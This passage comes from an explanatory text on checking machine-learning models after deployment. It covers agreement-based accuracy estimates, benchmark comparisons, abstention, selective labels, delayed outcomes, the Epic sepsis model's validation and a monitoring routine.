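2. For each pair, measure how often the two give the same answer on the benchmark and how often they do in deployment.
3. Transform both shares with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b through the pairs.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, estimate each network's accuracy from

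Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(benchmark accuracy) + b.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 92% of benchmark cases and 83% of deployment cases, and another pair agrees on 80% and 68%. After a probit transform of these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.86 and an intercept of −0.26. If accuracy follows the same line, a network with 90% benchmark accuracy should be right about 80% of the time in deployment.

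The method relies on accuracy following the same line as agreement. Baek and colleagues repeatedly found this in neural networks, but they have no proof, and it did not hold for the other kinds of model they tried. So there is no good reason to use the method with boosted trees, which do very well on tabular data.

On eight data sets where the pairs lay close to a line, the estimates were off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average. On two where they did not, the error was about 5 points, compared with about 12 for thresholded confidence. A user can check whether the pairs lie close to a line without any outcomes, which is an advantage over methods that give no warning. But networks can agree because they share a mistake. If they all rely on B, they will agree on nearly every case in both places, and the estimate will stay near 90% while accuracy falls to 40%.

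### Where these estimates fail

The largest comparison of such methods is by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*. It covers ten methods, 1,444 trained models and 29 data sets, of which 27 contain images and two contain text. For each data set, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means a perfect ranking. They called a method effective if it exceeded 0.7. These are some of the results:

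| Data set | What differs in the test | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and the like | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A fresh collection of photos | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals that supplied tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
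| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. This slightly understates the performance of thresholded confidence and agreement, which each exceeded 0.7 on 16 of the 25 data sets without artificial corruption, though most of the other methods did worse. The NICO++ result is probably good because changing the background is mostly a covariate shift.

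The clearest failures are on the three data sets that test a group for which an unstable feature is misleading. In CelebA, most blond people in the training photos are women, so networks learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour. They then classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence will rate such a network highly. Small group size alone does not explain these failures. When Yu and colleagues ranked models separately on each category of another collection, where no strong unstable link was present, five methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

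A method could also rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 15 points. That is fine for choosing between models but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough to use. None of the 29 data sets is tabular, so the results are a poor guide for hospitals and banks.

### Abstaining on uncertain cases

A model can also withhold a prediction when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This is called *selective prediction*, and it depends on the model being less confident where it is more often wrong. Better-calibrated probabilities alone can't correct a wrong ranking of cases by confidence (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*).

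Suppose the benchmark rule answers only when A and B agree:

| Conditions | Cases answered | Accuracy if it answered everything | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Only B changed | 45% | 40% | 67% |
| Only A changed | 45% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Both changed | 45% | 25% | 33% |

On the benchmark, abstaining reduces the error rate from 10% to 4%. If B changes, abstaining still helps, but a third of the answers are wrong, nine times the rate users expect. If A changes, abstaining slightly lowers accuracy because the rule withholds answers in the cases where B is right and A is wrong.

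Erik Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that letting models abstain raised average accuracy on image and text data but widened the accuracy gaps between groups, especially where unstable features were involved. For some groups, accuracy fell as models abstained more.

The abstention rate is still worth monitoring because it is available immediately, without any outcomes. Here it rises from 30% to 55%. The cases the model answered most need checking, since people already look at the ones it declined to answer.

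### When the decision determines whose outcome is known

Researchers call outcomes that are visible only after certain decisions *selective labels*. A bank that wants to use its credit model at a new branch has this problem on top of a covariate shift. Suppose these are its records:

| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Approved | 720 | 40 |
| Approved, and the model was wrong | 72 | 12 |
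| Share of applicants at the new branch | 50% | 50% |

The model was wrong for 84 of the 760 approved applicants, or 11%. It is wrong for 10% of salaried people and 30% of self-employed people, so its error rate will be 20% at the new branch, where half the applicants are self-employed.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to correct for both problems together. Let L be the model's error on a case and D be 1 if the bank approved the applicant and 0 if it didn't. The expected error in deployment is the average over all past applicants of

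(share in deployment / share in the benchmark) × (D / chance of approval) × L.

An approved salaried applicant gets a weight of (0.5/0.8)/0.9 = 0.69, and an approved self-employed one gets (0.5/0.2)/0.2 = 12.5. The estimate is (72 × 0.69 + 12 × 12.5)/1,000 = 20%, which is correct. Correcting only for the rejections, or only for the different mix of applicants, gives about 14%.

Twelve wrong predictions account for three quarters of the weighted estimate, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. Ulichney and Coston therefore train a second model to predict L from the features and average its predictions over the unlabelled deployment cases. They use the weighted labelled cases only to correct that model's mistakes. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the second model, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

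The method needs four assumptions:

- Approval depended only on recorded features, apart from chance.
- P(Y|X) is the same at the new branch.
- Every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.
- No kind of applicant is enormously more common at the new branch than in the records.

The data can't confirm the first two. If loan officers approved the self-employed applicants who seemed most reliable in conversation, the 40 borrowers are a poor guide to the 160 rejected applicants, and weighting by recorded features won't fix that.

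Ulichney and Coston tested the method on intensive-care records, with one hospital as the benchmark and three others as deployment. They first simulated the outcomes so that they would know the right answer. Their estimates had the least bias at all three deployment hospitals, although simpler methods sometimes had similar total error. They then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For a marker of heart strain, the uncorrected estimate of the model's error was significantly lower than theirs at two of the hospitals. Neither estimate can be checked, because the untested patients have no results. In further simulations, all the methods became more biased as unrecorded reasons for testing or concept shift grew stronger.

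*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a check that takes little work. It compares a model of the experts' decisions with a model of outcomes trained only on the cases the experts took on. If the outcome model predicts high risk in cases that experts confidently screened out, either the model or the experts are wrong. The check doesn't show which, but it identifies cases worth investigating.

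The better remedy is to make a few decisions at random. If the bank approves a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise reject, each one approved represents 50 such applicants, and the bank no longer has to assume that its records contain every reason for a rejection. It will lose money on some of these loans in exchange for the information. A hospital could order a harmless blood test for a few patients chosen at random.

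### When outcomes arrive late

Late outcomes make early scores misleading, because the first outcomes to arrive are seldom typical. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about whether various events will happen within a year, and 30 of the events do happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 15 questions have resolved as "yes" and none as "no", since a question can resolve as "no" only at the deadline. If the forecaster said 90% every time, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.01 at that point. The final score is 0.57, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

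Loans have a similar problem, because a default can show up in the second month while full repayment takes years. The solution is to group predictions by the date they were made and score a group only once both outcomes have had time to arrive. With the 90-day definition of a bad loan, the newest group that can be scored is at least three months old, so a change in January will not appear in the scores before April.

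An early substitute for the final outcome, such as a missed first payment for a loan default, can shorten the wait. But like any other feature, it can stop predicting the outcome. For example, a bank that starts sending payment reminders may reduce missed first payments without reducing defaults. The bank should therefore keep comparing the substitute with final outcomes as they come in.

### What a small labelled sample can do

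Someone who can get outcomes for a few deployment cases, for instance by paying experts to review them, needs much weaker assumptions. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error from n randomly chosen cases is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n),

which is about 8 percentage points for 100 cases and about 4 for 400. A sample of 100 misses the true accuracy by about 3 points on average. Thresholded confidence matched or beat that on the easier image shifts but did much worse on new subtypes, and its users had no way to tell which situation they were in. The labelled sample is equally good under any kind of shift, provided that the reviewers judge the cases correctly.

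When an outcome is rare, it helps to sample cases with and without an alert separately. If 3% of hospital stays involve sepsis, a random sample of 100 stays will include about three cases, too few to estimate what share an alert catches. Suppose instead that a hospital has 1,000 stays with an alert and 9,000 without. Reviewers check 100 of the stays with an alert and find 20 cases of sepsis, then check 400 of those without and find 4. This implies about 200 cases with an alert and 90 without, so the alert catches about 69% of cases. The estimate of 90 is rough because it rests on only four cases, so any extra reviews should go to stays without an alert.

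Labeling the cases on which models disagree is a more efficient way to choose between them. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) reports a selection method that finds a nearly best model with fewer labels than competing methods. But cases on which models disagree are harder than average, so accuracy on them is not an estimate of accuracy in use.

### How the Epic sepsis model's weakness came to light

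Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The independent test that drew wide attention, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, June 2021), examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet. At the study's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

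Much of the difference comes from what counts as a success. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are an imprecise record of whether and when sepsis began. The Michigan team also excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

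Each hospital could have found this out before switching the alerts on by running the model silently for a while, computing scores without showing them to anyone, and counting only the scores from before treatment. At Michigan's rate, about 1,400 stays would include 100 with sepsis, which is enough to measure an AUROC of 0.63 to within about 0.06 and so rule out 0.76. The 1,400 stays are less than 4% of the number in the 2021 study.

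The second version ranks patients much better, but a high AUROC doesn't show how useful the alerts are. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of their four sites so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

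Measured performance also depends on whether scoring is done per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC for the second version of the sepsis model of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The per-prediction figure is closer to the situation of a nurse who has to react to the current score.

Once the alerts are on, they can also affect the outcomes used to judge them. The definition of sepsis in these studies requires orders for a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create a recorded case of sepsis and then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the second version was introduced, which is mildly reassuring, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the first. By August 2025,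 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Return predictors that fade after publication

In finance, trading on a signal can directly weaken it. If many investors learn that a feature predicts high returns, they buy the shares that have it, which raises the price and lowers the return for later buyers.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 features that published studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with their returns in the original study's data, portfolios based on these features earned 26% less between the end of that data and publication, and 58% less after publication.

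The 26% drop occurred before anyone outside could have read the study, so it includes the effect of features that had looked good by chance. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on that effect and attribute the other 32 points to investors who traded on the research. Two findings support this explanation. Returns held up better in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where investors would find it hardest to exploit the signal. After publication, the portfolios also moved more closely with those based on other published features, as expected if the same people were buying them. Still, trading became cheaper over these decades, so the timing alone does not prove that publication caused the drop in returns.

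Returns arrive every month, but an investor who watches one feature could take decades to notice such a decline. Suppose a portfolio earns 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 3%, and its average return falls by 58%, or 0.29 points. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, the investor would need about 840 months, or 70 years, of returns for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. McLean and Pontiff could detect the decline because they pooled 97 features. An investor can pool features too, and can watch for rising correlations with other known strategies, which show up much sooner than a change in average return. It also makes sense to discount a published signal from the first day instead of waiting for proof that it has weakened.

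### A monitoring routine

The sepsis model and the return predictors both had outcomes that someone could have used earlier. A routine for doing so needs a person who is responsible for it and limits that are set before deployment:

1. **Log each prediction when it is made.** Record the features exactly as the model received them, the time each one became available, the model's version, the prediction, whether anyone saw it, and what they did next. Log technical failures too, such as a join that filled in zeros. Without the times, nobody can later separate a warning from a copy of the doctor's suspicion.
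2. **Check the inputs every day.** Look at missing values, the frequencies of features and their combinations, the abstention rate and the average confidence. A change is a reason to investigate and to label more cases, but not by itself a reason to retrain.
3. **Label a random sample every month,** including cases where the model was confident. Add extra cases from groups that matter or where models disagree, and keep them separate from the random sample. If outcomes depend on decisions, make a few decisions at random where that is safe.
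4. **Set the alarm in advance.** With 100 labels a month and an accuracy of 80%, an alarm at fewer than 70 right answers will go off by chance in about 7% of years. If accuracy falls to 65%, it will go off in the first month about 83% of the time. If accuracy falls only to 75%, it will go off in about one month in ten, so the last six months' labels should have a pooled test as well.
5. **Compare with a simple rule** on the same cases, such as the latest official figure that beat Google Flu Trends. If the model no longer beats it, use the rule until someone has found the cause.

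What to do after an alarm depends on the cause:

| What the investigation finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A sensor or data feed has failed | Repair it, and use the feature's average in the meantime |
| The mix of cases has changed, but the links hold | Reweight the old data or add new cases, then retrain |
| A feature has become less accurate | Keep it and refit the weights on recent labelled cases |
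| A feature's direction has reversed or could reverse unnoticed | Drop it |
| A feature records what people did because of the prediction, or arrives too late to help | Drop it, even if accuracy on past records falls |
| Accuracy has fallen and nobody can find the cause | Go back to the simple rule and label more cases |

When a model is retrained, the newest records come from a period when it was already influencing decisions. A bank that retrains only on borrowers its model approved will therefore learn nothing about the people it turns away. To avoid this, the new training data should include the randomly chosen decisions, with their proper weights. The new version should then score the same cases as the old one, without affecting decisions, until enough outcomes have arrived to compare them.
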